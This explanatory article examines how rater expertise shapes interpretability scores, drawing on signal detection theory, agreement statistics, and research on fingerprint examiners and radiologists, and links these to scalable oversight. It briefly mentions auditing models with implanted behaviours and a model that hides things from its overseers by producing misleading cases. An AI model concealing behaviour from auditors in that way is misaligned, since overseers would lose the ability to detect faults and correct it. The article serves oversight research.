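# How evaluator expertise changes measured interpretability, and what that means for oversight

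## Interpretability scores and who produces them

Interpretability research tries to work out how an AI model arrives at its outputs, often by examining the numbers inside the model. To test whether an explanation of those numbers helps anyone, researchers give it to human raters, set them a task about the model and count the correct answers to produce an interpretability score. Many raters are crowd workers or students who have never worked with a neural network. Auditors, who search an AI system for unwanted behaviour, may know far more, or may be AI agents. If trained auditors can learn more from a model's insides than untrained raters can, published scores understate how useful the explanations are. The scores overstate it if raters do well for reasons that would not help an auditor.

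In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) produced their scores by asking people to predict which photographs activate a unit of an image-recognition network. In each trial, a participant sees nine photographs that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then has to pick which of two new photographs also activates it strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. A green box then marks the right answer. There is no time limit, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The task needs no technical vocabulary, and the experimenters told lay participants that the strongly activating pictures were the "favorite images" of a "computer program".

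### What the rater is looking at

The network in that trial, InceptionV1, sorts photographs into categories. Like other neural networks, it passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. These use weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and produce activations, which are numbers that depend on the input. Weights and activations together are the model internals, as opposed to the inputs and outputs that any user can see. A feature is a unit, or a direction in the activations (a fixed mixture of many units), that responds to some pattern in the input, such as stripes or a dog's face.

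Researchers can show a person what a unit responds to with photographs or with feature visualization, which starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to push the unit's activation as high as possible. Without constraints, this procedure gives noisy pictures, so researchers add some that make the result look more natural. Borowski and colleagues note that the constraints may give a distorted view of what the unit responds to, and that an image made to maximize activation can miss patterns that activate the unit at, for instance, 70% of its maximum.

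Single units are hard to explain because many of them respond to several unrelated patterns. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns the activations h into a list of coefficients z that are mostly zero, then reconstructs h as b + Dz, where b is a constant and each column of D is one direction. Training keeps the reconstruction error ‖h − b − Dz‖² small while limiting how many coefficients are active at once. Each column of D then becomes a candidate feature, but the training objective does not reward features for being meaningful. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat any description of a feature as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

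### Ways of testing an explanation

The photograph trial tests forward prediction, in which the evaluator gets an explanation and a new input and predicts what the model will do. Researchers run the same test on language models, using text instead of pictures. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, the evaluator is itself a language model, GPT-5-mini. Three people recruited at a university, with high-school-level English, repeated the procedure for 30 features and made 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini matched them 97.3% of the time, though the resulting scores correlated less closely, at 0.74. The check shows that GPT-5-mini can stand in for lay raters, but not how either would compare with someone who knows the network.

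In a harder test, the evaluator predicts the effect of a change. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different spot. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy in which the unit stayed more active. If the unit responds to pictures of dogs, choosing reliably requires some idea of which part of the dog activates it, because both copies still show a dog.

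Other tests drop the pair of options. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people a sparse-autoencoder feature through a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature fires. Some participants then clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. The score compares the click with that photograph's heatmap. Let p be the fraction of pixels that are no more active than the clicked one, and m the fraction that are no more active than the image's average. A click above the average scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), and a click below it scores 0.5 × p/m. If the average sits at the 60th percentile and the click lands at the 90th, the score is 0.875. A click on a spot of average activation always scores 0.5, whether the feature fires in one corner or all over the picture, so scores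 from different models are comparable.

For the naming test, participants described the feature in their own words. CLIP, a vision-language model, scored how well each description fitted the activating image regions, and a second measure scored the agreement between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Both measures can bias comparisons between lay and expert raters, because a specialist who names a feature more precisely than everyone else lowers the agreement score and may not get a higher fit score if CLIP handles the technical term badly.

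Rating takes less work, since the evaluator only reads an explanation and judges how good it is, or picks the better of two. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two annotators rate the plausibility of machine-written interpretations of 40 features, and their ratings were within one point of each other on 92.5% of them. That is good agreement, but two people can find the same wrong description plausible. Feeling that you understand a feature is also a poor guide to whether you do. Of the six vision models that Colin and colleagues tested, DINOv2 had the features that people named most confidently, but it came last on the clicking test. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They give more weight to a description that predicts activation on unseen examples, and more still to one that also holds up against deliberately difficult near-misses.

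In all of these tests, the evaluator gets a feature and a question about it. The auditor of a whole model gets neither and has to find out what, if anything, is wrong. In *AuditBench* (2026), for example, an AI agent investigates 56 models that each have one of 14 implanted behaviours.

### How real the task is, and how real the people are

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort interpretability evaluations into three levels, which have become the standard classification. They define a system as interpretable if it can be presented to a human in terms that the human understands, so their definition includes a person.

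Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task, or part of it. To find out whether an explanation helps doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use it in diagnosis and compare the benefit with that of explanations written by other people. This method gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit large numbers of lay participants. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores an explanation by some formal property, such as how few terms it contains, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where experiments with people have already validated that property.

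The photograph, patch, clicking and naming tests are all human-grounded. AI evaluators fit the 2017 scheme less well. GPT-5-mini in *C²R* works as a formal proxy, backed by a small check against people. The agent in *AuditBench* does something close to the real job in place of a human, and the scheme has no category for that.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it. Scores from crowd workers can support the claim that one kind of picture is more informative than another for ordinary viewers, but a claim that the same picture would help somebody find a hidden flaw in a model needs different evidence.

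### A score belongs to a method, an evaluator and a task

Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for every real-world task, a column for every explanation method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. They include the user's expertise only as one of the properties that make tasks similar or different. Here, expertise needs its own dimension in the table, because a feature visualization has no interpretability apart from how well particular people did with it on a particular task.

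The method is what researchers usually vary on purpose. When Borowski and colleagues replaced synthetic reference images with photographs, accuracy rose from 82% to 92%. But the task also affects accuracy. Synthetic images made with the same visualization method for the same network gave only about 67% in the patch experiment, where people with no reference images reached 60%. Part of the drop from 82% could come from the raters, who were crowd workers instead of laboratory participants.

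The 50% baseline is also unreliable. Colin and colleagues repeated the two-image choice test but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the feature. Accuracy was still above chance, at 60.0% for one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32, apparently because people could use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. An earlier study had ranked ResNet-50 as more interpretable, at 83% against 80%, but the order reverses when those scores are measured from the new baselines.

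High scores can also have little to do with what a model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments in which some automated metrics gave similar total scores to features from trained models and features from models with randomised weights. An evaluator who knew the model might notice a difference between the two.

### Four kinds of expertise

"Expert" is a vague description of an evaluator, because at least four kinds of knowledge could change a score, and a person can have any of them without the others.

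Subject-matter expertise is knowledge of what the model's inputs depict. One photograph in Colin and colleagues' study shows a mud turtle, and a zoologist might recognise a shell pattern that others would call "brown texture". Machine-learning expertise is knowledge of how networks work in general, for example that one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Tool expertise comes from practice with a particular method. Someone who has looked at thousands of feature visualizations knows which swirls are side effects of the optimisation. Model expertise is familiarity with one network, such as researchers gain by studying it unit by unit for years.

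*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) supports dividing expertise this way and objects to placing people on a single line from novice to expert. It separates formal knowledge, such as the mathematics of training, from instrumental knowledge, which people get by using tools, and personal knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to write down. Each can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the wider social setting. Suresh and colleagues applied the scheme to 58 interpretability papers and found that only two described personal knowledge of machine learning, which includes an intuition for how a given network looks. Knowledge also carries over between areas. The paper cites clinicians who knew little about AI but understood from other medical technology that a model's output would sometimes be wrong, and could suggest cases to test it on.

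The experiments on network features mix these kinds of expertise. Borowski and colleagues counted people as experts if they were familiar with or had worked with convolutional networks, the type that InceptionV1 belongs to. Most also knew feature visualization, so machine-learning and tool expertise largely overlapped. In the patch experiment, the "experts" were the paper's two first authors. They knew the method and had designed the task, so their performance is a reasonable upper bound for humans, but they are a poor sample of specialists.

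In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. Thirteen of the 128 did not report the number of participants. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors, many used college students, and some relied on two or three domain experts.

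The 0.7% figure almost certainly underestimates how often researchers test explanations on people, because Suh and colleagues read only papers with particular phrases in the title or abstract. Borowski and colleagues' paper reports such a test, but its abstract uses "human participants" and none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found user testing in one in five. Their observations about missing information don't depend on the search in the same way, because they come from reading the papers. When researchers don't report who the raters were, nobody can tell which kind of expertise a score reflects.

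### Why this matters for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may surpass people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares this with a 2016 definition, which is about making good use of limited human attention. The difference affects the choice of evaluator, because adding ordinary raters may help if attention is scarce, but they may all miss the same fault if the shortage is of ability. The 2026 paper also found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

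Model internals are attractive for oversight because they offer evidence about a system even when the supervisor cannot check its answers. Somebody still has to read that evidence, and an interpretability score measures how well a particular group of people did so. A developer who drops a tool because crowd workers could not use it may lose something valuable to a trained auditor. It is also risky to trust a tool because crowd workers scored 90% on an easy choice between two pictures, since auditors who use it may still miss the behaviour they are looking for.

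Bowman and colleagues' experiment shows how much results can depend on who takes part. They used a design called sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only judge the result at the end. In this first version, an answer key replaced the experts, and participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

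Those results cover four of the five people hired for each task and leave out the fifth, who did better than the model. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the excluded participant scored 84% without any help, against 57% for the others. On a timed reading test, the scores were 89% and 49%. The design calls for supervisors who are less capable than the model, so leaving these two people out was defensible. But with only five people per task, one recruit's ability was enough to determine whether the experiment tested scalable oversight.

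## Measuring skill, caution and agreement

Bowman and colleagues could score participants by their percentage of correct answers because every question had one right option. Auditors often have to decide instead whether to report a problem with each feature of a model. An auditor who reports almost everything will catch most of the problems, even without being any good at recognising them. A fair comparison of two evaluators therefore needs separate measures of how well each tells faulty cases from sound ones and how readily each reports a problem.

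### Equal skill, unequal scores

Psychologists get these two numbers from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions made on uncertain evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a hypothetical example in which two people study 25 photographs of faces, then see the same faces mixed with 25 new ones and say which are old. Person A calls 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones "old", and so is right 84% of the time. Person B calls 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones "old", and so is right only 74% of the time. According to the theory, B's memory is just as good as A's despite the lower score, but B needs less familiarity before saying "old".

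The hit rate, H, is the share of real cases (here, old faces) to which the evaluator says yes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of all other cases to which the evaluator says yes. Signal detection theory assumes that every case gives the evaluator some evidence, and that the evaluator says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Real cases give stronger evidence on average, but the strength varies from case to case, so the bell curves for the two kinds of case overlap. An evaluator who lowers the threshold gets more hits and more false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap.

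Discriminability is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An evaluator with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The response criterion is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks:

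c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the evaluator is strict, and a negative c means the evaluator says yes easily. Person A has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Person B also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −1.

Percent correct can rank the same two auditors either way, depending on the share of cases that are faulty. Suppose both auditors have a d′ of 1.5. The first has a c of 0 and gets 77% hits and 23% false alarms. The second is stricter, with a c of 0.5, and gets 60% hits and 11% false alarms. If half of the cases are faulty, the proportion correct is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, a formula that appears in teaching material from the University of Birmingham, so the first auditor scores 77% and the second 75%. If only 5% of the cases are faulty, the first auditor still scores 77%, but the second scores 88%, and somebody who never reports a fault scores 95%.

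The remedy depends on which of the two numbers is low. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually they have become stricter about calling an item faulty, so measures meant to sharpen their perception would fail. In 1949, the president of a North American radiology society noted that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that they used different thresholds. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a lax threshold first, then look again at the positive ones with a strict threshold.

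### When d′ depends on the threshold

The formula for d′ isolates skill only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Otherwise, Stanislaw and Todorov warn, d′ changes when the evaluator becomes more or less cautious, even if the overlap between the curves stays the same. Unlike a yes/no test, a test in which evaluators rate each case on a graded scale can reveal this problem, because each step on the scale acts as a separate threshold with its own hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting H against F at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under this curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance and does not depend on any one threshold.

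Fingerprint examination is a good test of the equal-width assumption. Examiners compare latent prints, which people leave by accident at crime scenes, with clean prints from known people. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners each received 100 pairs of prints, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different fingers. The examiners did not know these proportions (To and Cuellar, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 2026). For each pair, they could identify a match, exclude one, call the comparison inconclusive, or judge the latent print too poor to use. They identified 62.6% of the matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2%. They wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs and excluded 69.8%.

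If "yes" means an identification, these rates give a d′ of about 3.2 and a c of about 1.3, which is very strict. If "yes" means any answer except an exclusion, the same examiners and prints give a hit rate of 95.8%, a false-alarm rate of 30.2% and a d′ of only 2.2. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a model to an earlier test of fingerprint examiners and estimated that the curve for matching pairs was about 1.5 times as wide as the curve for non-matching pairs. A difference in that direction would make d′ look larger at the stricter threshold. So if one group of evaluators is much more cautious than another, a gap in d′ between them may partly reflect that caution, and researchers would do better to collect ratings.

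A smaller problem is that d′ is infinite when the hit rate is 100% or the false-alarm rate is 0%, which happens often when each crowd worker sees only ten or twenty cases. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total that each is divided by, before calculating the rates.

### What a forced choice measures

Borowski and colleagues avoided the problem of caution by making participants choose one of two photographs. In a forced-choice task of this kind, the rater compares the evidence from the two options and picks the stronger. The difference between two noisy amounts of evidence has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one amount, so the conversion is

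d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

This assumes that raters have no preference for the left or the right picture. The 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found with synthetic images corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, and the 92% with natural photographs to about 2.0. The same gain in accuracy raises d′ more when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.36 to d′, while going from 82% to 92% adds about 0.7. Going from 95% to 97% adds 0.33, so a small gap in accuracy between lay and expert raters on an easy task may reflect a considerable difference in skill.

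The forced choice does not show how the same person would behave in an audit, where nobody guarantees that one of two options is right. Suppose an auditor with a d′ of 2.0 goes through 1,000 features, ten of which are faulty. With a c of 0, the auditor finds about eight of the ten but also reports 157 sound features, so about 95% of the reports are wrong. With a c of 1, the auditor finds five and wrongly reports about 23. Both results are compatible with 92% accuracy in the two-picture test, and which one is better depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much work it takes to check a false report.

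### Experts do not share a threshold

Trained specialists still disagree about how much evidence is enough. In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) showed 56 practising examiners small parts of a latent print and uncovered more of it in 13 steps. At each step, they compared the visible part with a clean print from the same finger. In one of the two sequences, six examiners never declared a match, even with the whole print in view, and one declared a match at every step, starting with the smallest fragment.

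Aggadi and colleagues could not tell whether the examiner who matched the smallest fragment was extraordinarily skilled or lax, because all their pairs matched. To find out, they would have needed many non-matching pairs, since examiners make false identifications in only about 0.1% of such comparisons. Examiners who wanted certainty more strongly made somewhat more identifications (r = 0.31), as did those under more stress (r = 0.27). These correlations are tentative because the researchers tested several without correcting for multiple comparisons. An interpretability test made up only of models with known faults would have the same limitation as a test with only matching pairs. It would measure how often auditors report faults that exist, but not whether they would also report faults in sound models.

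When enough people judge the same cases, researchers can estimate each person's threshold. In *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) reanalysed a test in which 169 examiners made 17,121 comparisons. Before each comparison, the examiner decided whether the latent print contained enough detail to identify anyone. The researchers measured how much information a print contained by the share of examiners who said yes. For prints on which examiners disagreed, the majority opinion of the others predicted an individual's decision 81% of the time. Adding that individual's general readiness to say yes raised this to 86%. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from examiners who changed their decisions when they saw the same print again.

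Mammogram readers vary in a similar way. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed eight Dutch radiologists through 106,093 screening mammograms. Individual radiologists caught between 51.5% and 75.0% of cancers, and those who referred more women for further tests tended to catch a larger share (r = 0.75). This suggests that the radiologists differed in their threshold for referral, though some may also have been better readers.

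A shift in the threshold for declaring a match can greatly change how strong the evidence from a declared match is. Thompson measured this strength with the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It shows how many times more often examiners declare a match when the prints match than when they don't. At the threshold examiners used in the earlier test, the ratio was about 500. A lower threshold would let them catch more true matches, but lowering it by a quarter of a standard deviation would halve the ratio to about 250, and lowering it by about one standard deviation would reduce the ratio to 39.

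### Agreement and chance

All the measures so far require an answer key. Researchers often have none, for example when people describe a feature in their own words, and then they fall back on inter-rater reliability. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but raters who guess will also agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

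Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had said yes as often as they actually did, but to cases picked at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction depends heavily on how often raters say yes. The table below compares two pairs of raters. Each pair judges 100 cases and agrees on 90. The last row gives the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is 2pₒ − 1 for yes/no decisions.

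| | Each rater flags 50 cases | Each rater flags 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the case | 45 | 0 |
| Only one flags it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags it | 45 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the second column, the two raters never flagged the same case, and kappa is the only one of the three measures that reveals this. The drop in kappa is therefore informative here, although critics often treat such a drop as a fault in the statistic.

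Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, argue against kappa using data from the English breast screening programme. Two readers, from a pool of 192, independently looked at the mammograms of each of 401,682 women and decided whether to recall her for further tests. They agreed on 93.6% of the women who came for their first screening and 97.2% of those who had come before and whose older images were available for comparison, but kappa was 0.62 for both groups. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa failed to reflect a real improvement, and that it is unsuitable when the outcome is rare or its frequency differs between groups. They recommend raw agreement, PABAK and a similar measure, Gwet's AC.

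Their own counts support a more mixed verdict. Readers recalled about 9% of women at a first screening and under 4% at later ones, which raised chance agreement from 83% to 93%. When one reader recalled a woman, the other did too in 65% of cases at first screenings and 63% at later ones. Overall agreement rose because readers recalled fewer women, while their agreement on whom to recall did not improve. For auditors looking for rare faults, agreement on the flagged cases matters most, so a study should publish the full table of counts and not just one coefficient.

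Agreement also depends on how many answers the scale offers. For another dataset, Hicklin and colleagues chose prints because earlier examiners had disagreed about them, then had 121 examiners compare them. On a scale with three conclusions, two examiners gave the same answer 59% of the time and opposite answers 7% of the time. When the researchers counted the same examiners' finer answers on a seven-step scale, exact agreement fell to 40% and direct opposition to 3%.

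For numerical ratings, such as how plausible an explanation is from 1 to 7, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases:

ICC = σ²(cases) / [σ²(cases) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error)]

The term σ²(raters) is the variance that arises because some raters give higher marks than others. Some versions of the coefficient leave it out and measure only whether raters put the cases in the same order. With variances of 4 for cases, 1 for raters and 3 for error, the coefficient is 0.50 with the rater term and 0.57 without it, so researchers have to report which version they used. The coefficient also falls when the cases are all alike, so the same raters can have a high value on a set of very good and very bad explanations and a low one on a set of mediocre explanations.

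Crowdsourced studies seldom have every worker rate every case. Krippendorff's alpha handles missing ratings, any number of raters, and categories as well as numbers:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For categories, any disagreement counts as 1. For numbers, disagreement is usually the squared difference, so ratings of 1 and 7 count as a far larger disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4. Rare outcomes affect alpha much as they affect kappa, and alpha is also about −0.05 for the raters in the table who flag five cases each.

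### Averaging several raters

Many interpretability studies average the answers of several raters, which removes part of the noise. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

r(k) = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If ten lay raters each have a reliability of 0.3, their average has a reliability of 0.81. A single specialist with a reliability of 0.6 looks worse, but the average of three such specialists would reach 0.82. A study that compares a crowd's pooled answer with individual experts' answers is therefore comparing group sizes as well as expertise.

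The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Averaging does not remove an error they share. If every lay rater mistakes the same artifact of feature visualization for a real pattern, the average of a hundred ratings will be extremely reliable and still wrong.

### Agreement is not accuracy

In Quinn and colleagues' data, 5,577 of the women screened were diagnosed with cancer at that screening, at the next one, or in between. The two readers agreed on 90% of these women. They both recalled 2,564 and both passed 2,464, so in almost half of the cases where they agreed, both had independently passed a woman who turned out to have cancer. Many of these cancers may not have been visible yet, since 2,117 of the 5,577 were found only at the next scheduled screening, usually three years later. But the agreement rate doesn't show how many cancers the readers could have caught.

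Research on fingerprint examiners has gone furthest in separating consistency from correctness. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) measured how often an examiner reaches the same decision twice (repeatability) and how often a second examiner reaches it (reproducibility). The researchers sent each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. When judging whether a latent print had enough detail to identify anyone, examiners repeated 92.2% of their decisions within days and 89.7% after seven months, so forgetting seems to have mattered little.

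The difficulty of the pair mattered much more. Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult. When a different examiner judged the pair, the figures were 85% and 55%. Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014), in *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, argue for this reason that a single error rate for fingerprint comparison is too coarse. Researchers comparing two groups of evaluators should therefore give both groups the same cases, or cases known to be equally hard.

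Ulery and colleagues also measured how often mistakes were repeated. Examiners who had wrongly excluded a matching pair made the same mistake again on that pair in 68 of 226 retests (30%). A different examiner would have made it an estimated 19% of the time. When the first examiner had not made the mistake, the second made it only 5.5% of the time. Some pairs evidently mislead people in general, so two examiners are not independent checks. A second opinion is still valuable. The examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching pairs, and Ulery and colleagues estimate that review by a second examiner who did not know the first decision would have reduced this to 1.7%. Having the first examiner look again months later would have reduced it to 2.7%.

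False identifications are more serious, because they can help to convict an innocent person. The 169 examiners in the original test made only six, and no two examiners made the same one, which suggested that a second examiner would have caught them all. Hicklin and colleagues later had to withdraw that conclusion, because several false identifications recurred when they gave examiners pairs that had caused errors before or seemed likely to. The 2025 test used a broader set of pairs and again found no repeated false identifications, though second examiners reproduced 15% of the false exclusions. How well a second reader protects against error therefore depends on how misleading the cases are, and a model that has learned to hide something from its overseers could produce many misleading ones.

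Small panels can also overstate how much experts agree. Groups of 9 to 15 examiners had earlier reached unanimous conclusions on seven of the pairs that Hicklin and colleagues used. After another 25 to 34 examiners had judged each pair, none of the seven conclusions was still unanimous. Researchers can't rely on experts to report their own error rates either. In the original test, 65% of the examiners were not aware of ever having wrongly excluded a matching pair, but 72% of those examiners did so at least once during the test.

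### Showing that two groups are equal

Researchers who compare lay and expert raters often report no statistically significant difference, but a study with too few participants can miss a real one. Suppose experts score 84% and lay raters 81%, with a standard error of 5 points on the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +13 points. The difference is not significant, but the result is compatible with experts being 13 points better, which would matter a great deal to anyone choosing auditors.

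To show that two groups are equal for practical purposes, researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they must decide how large a difference would matter, say 5 points in either direction, because otherwise they could widen the margin until any two groups counted as equivalent. Then they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that experts are at least 5 points better and the other that they are at least 5 points worse. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. In the example, this interval runs from about −5 to +11, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If the observed gap stayed at 3 points, the researchers would need about seventeen times as many participants to establish equivalence.

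A study also has to choose the right measure of skill. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Individual radiologists caught between 63% and 97% of the cancers and correctly cleared between 34% and 85% of the healthy women. The share of cancers caught did not differ significantly between radiologists who routinely read screening mammograms and those who did not (p = 0.999). That p-value doesn't establish that the groups were equal, because it doesn't show how wide the confidence interval is. The groups did differ in how often they correctly cleared healthy women. If they were equally good at catching cancers, the group with fewer false alarms had the higher d′, and a study that counted only the cancers caught would have missed that difference.

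## What perceptual experts can do that novices cannot

Radiologists and fingerprint examiners spend their careers looking at one kind of image, and psychologists have compared them with novices for decades. Nobody has spent nearly as long interpreting neural network features, so these two professions are the best available guide to what an interpretability auditor might gain from practice and what practice would not change.

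Even expert radiologists miss many abnormalities. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, put the error rate for medical images that contain an abnormality at about 33%, no better than seventy years earlier. They divide the radiologist's job into four steps: noticing a possible finding, deciding whether it is abnormal, classifying it and making a diagnosis. In most errors, the radiologist doesn't notice the finding and so can't apply medical knowledge to it.

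### What a glance is worth

Experts learn a good deal from a glance at an image, but much more from reading it carefully. In a 1975 experiment, radiologists who saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a d′ of about 1. When they could look for as long as they liked, their d′ was 2.5, according to Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*. For mammograms, d′ is about 1 after a quarter of a second and 1.9 without a time limit.

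Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, tested 16 radiologists, who had each examined more than 10,000 X-rays, and 18 final-year medical students. Participants saw a chest X-ray for 200 or 500 milliseconds and said whether it contained an abnormality. Half of the images were upside down. At 200 milliseconds, the students did no better than guessing. The radiologists did better on upright images than on upside-down ones, and the extra 300 milliseconds helped them only on upright images.

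The usual explanation is holistic processing, or seeing the parts of an image and the relations between them all at once. An expert compares this overall impression with a stored sense of what normal images look like. Turning the image upside down keeps every detail but disrupts the familiar arrangement, which is also why people find inverted faces hard to recognise. Waite and colleagues describe a similar experiment with mammograms, in which inversion made experienced radiologists less accurate but had no effect on residents (doctors still training in radiology).

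Bilalić and colleagues also found a limit to this explanation. In a second experiment, they marked a spot in advance and asked only whether the tissue there contained a nodule, a small round growth. The radiologists still beat the students, but neither inverting the image nor allowing extra time affected the radiologists' performance. Recognising a small object in a known place seems to depend much less on an overall impression of the image.

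Some of what radiologists detect at a glance isn't tied to a location in the image. When shown only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, they can tell it from a normal case somewhat better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.6. Raat and colleagues tested whether more viewing time strengthens this weak signal. Sixteen radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second, 11 others had no time limit, and 23 untrained observers did both versions. The radiologists outperformed the untrained observers, but extra time made no consistent difference to either group. The study did not test whether careful reading helps, because participants without a time limit were told to report their first impression and not to search the image.

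First impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave half-second judgments of the same mammograms on two occasions. Only 13 had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.6 between their own two sets of judgments, and the correlation between radiologists was 0.31.

Researchers dispute whether the first glance guides the careful reading that follows. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which people searched chest X-rays for nodules through a small window that moved with their gaze. Beforehand, they saw either a quarter-second preview of the X-ray or a meaningless pattern. Radiologists did equally well with or without the preview, while psychology students did worse with it. Most of the evidence for holistic processing comes from flat images, but CT and MRI scans are stacks of slices, with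 no single picture for a radiologist to take in.

### Looking in the right places

Experts usually find an abnormality sooner than novices and look at fewer places before finding it. Waite and colleagues report that radiologists reading mammograms looked directly at 67% of cancers within the first second. Novices searching a chest X-ray for nodules spend time on conspicuous but irrelevant structures such as the heart. Experts also use their peripheral vision more, which *Layered Development of Visual Search Expertise in Architects* describes in fields including sport and security screening.

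People can move their eyes like experts without diagnosing as accurately. Waite and colleagues describe a study that compared senior radiologists, residents and radiographers (the technicians who take X-rays and check their technical quality). The radiographers' eye movements did not differ significantly from the senior radiologists', while the residents' did, yet the residents made more accurate diagnoses than the radiographers. In another study, residents and mammography specialists looked at similar areas of the images, but the specialists were better at judging what they saw there. Eye movements also reach expert level earlier in training than accuracy does.

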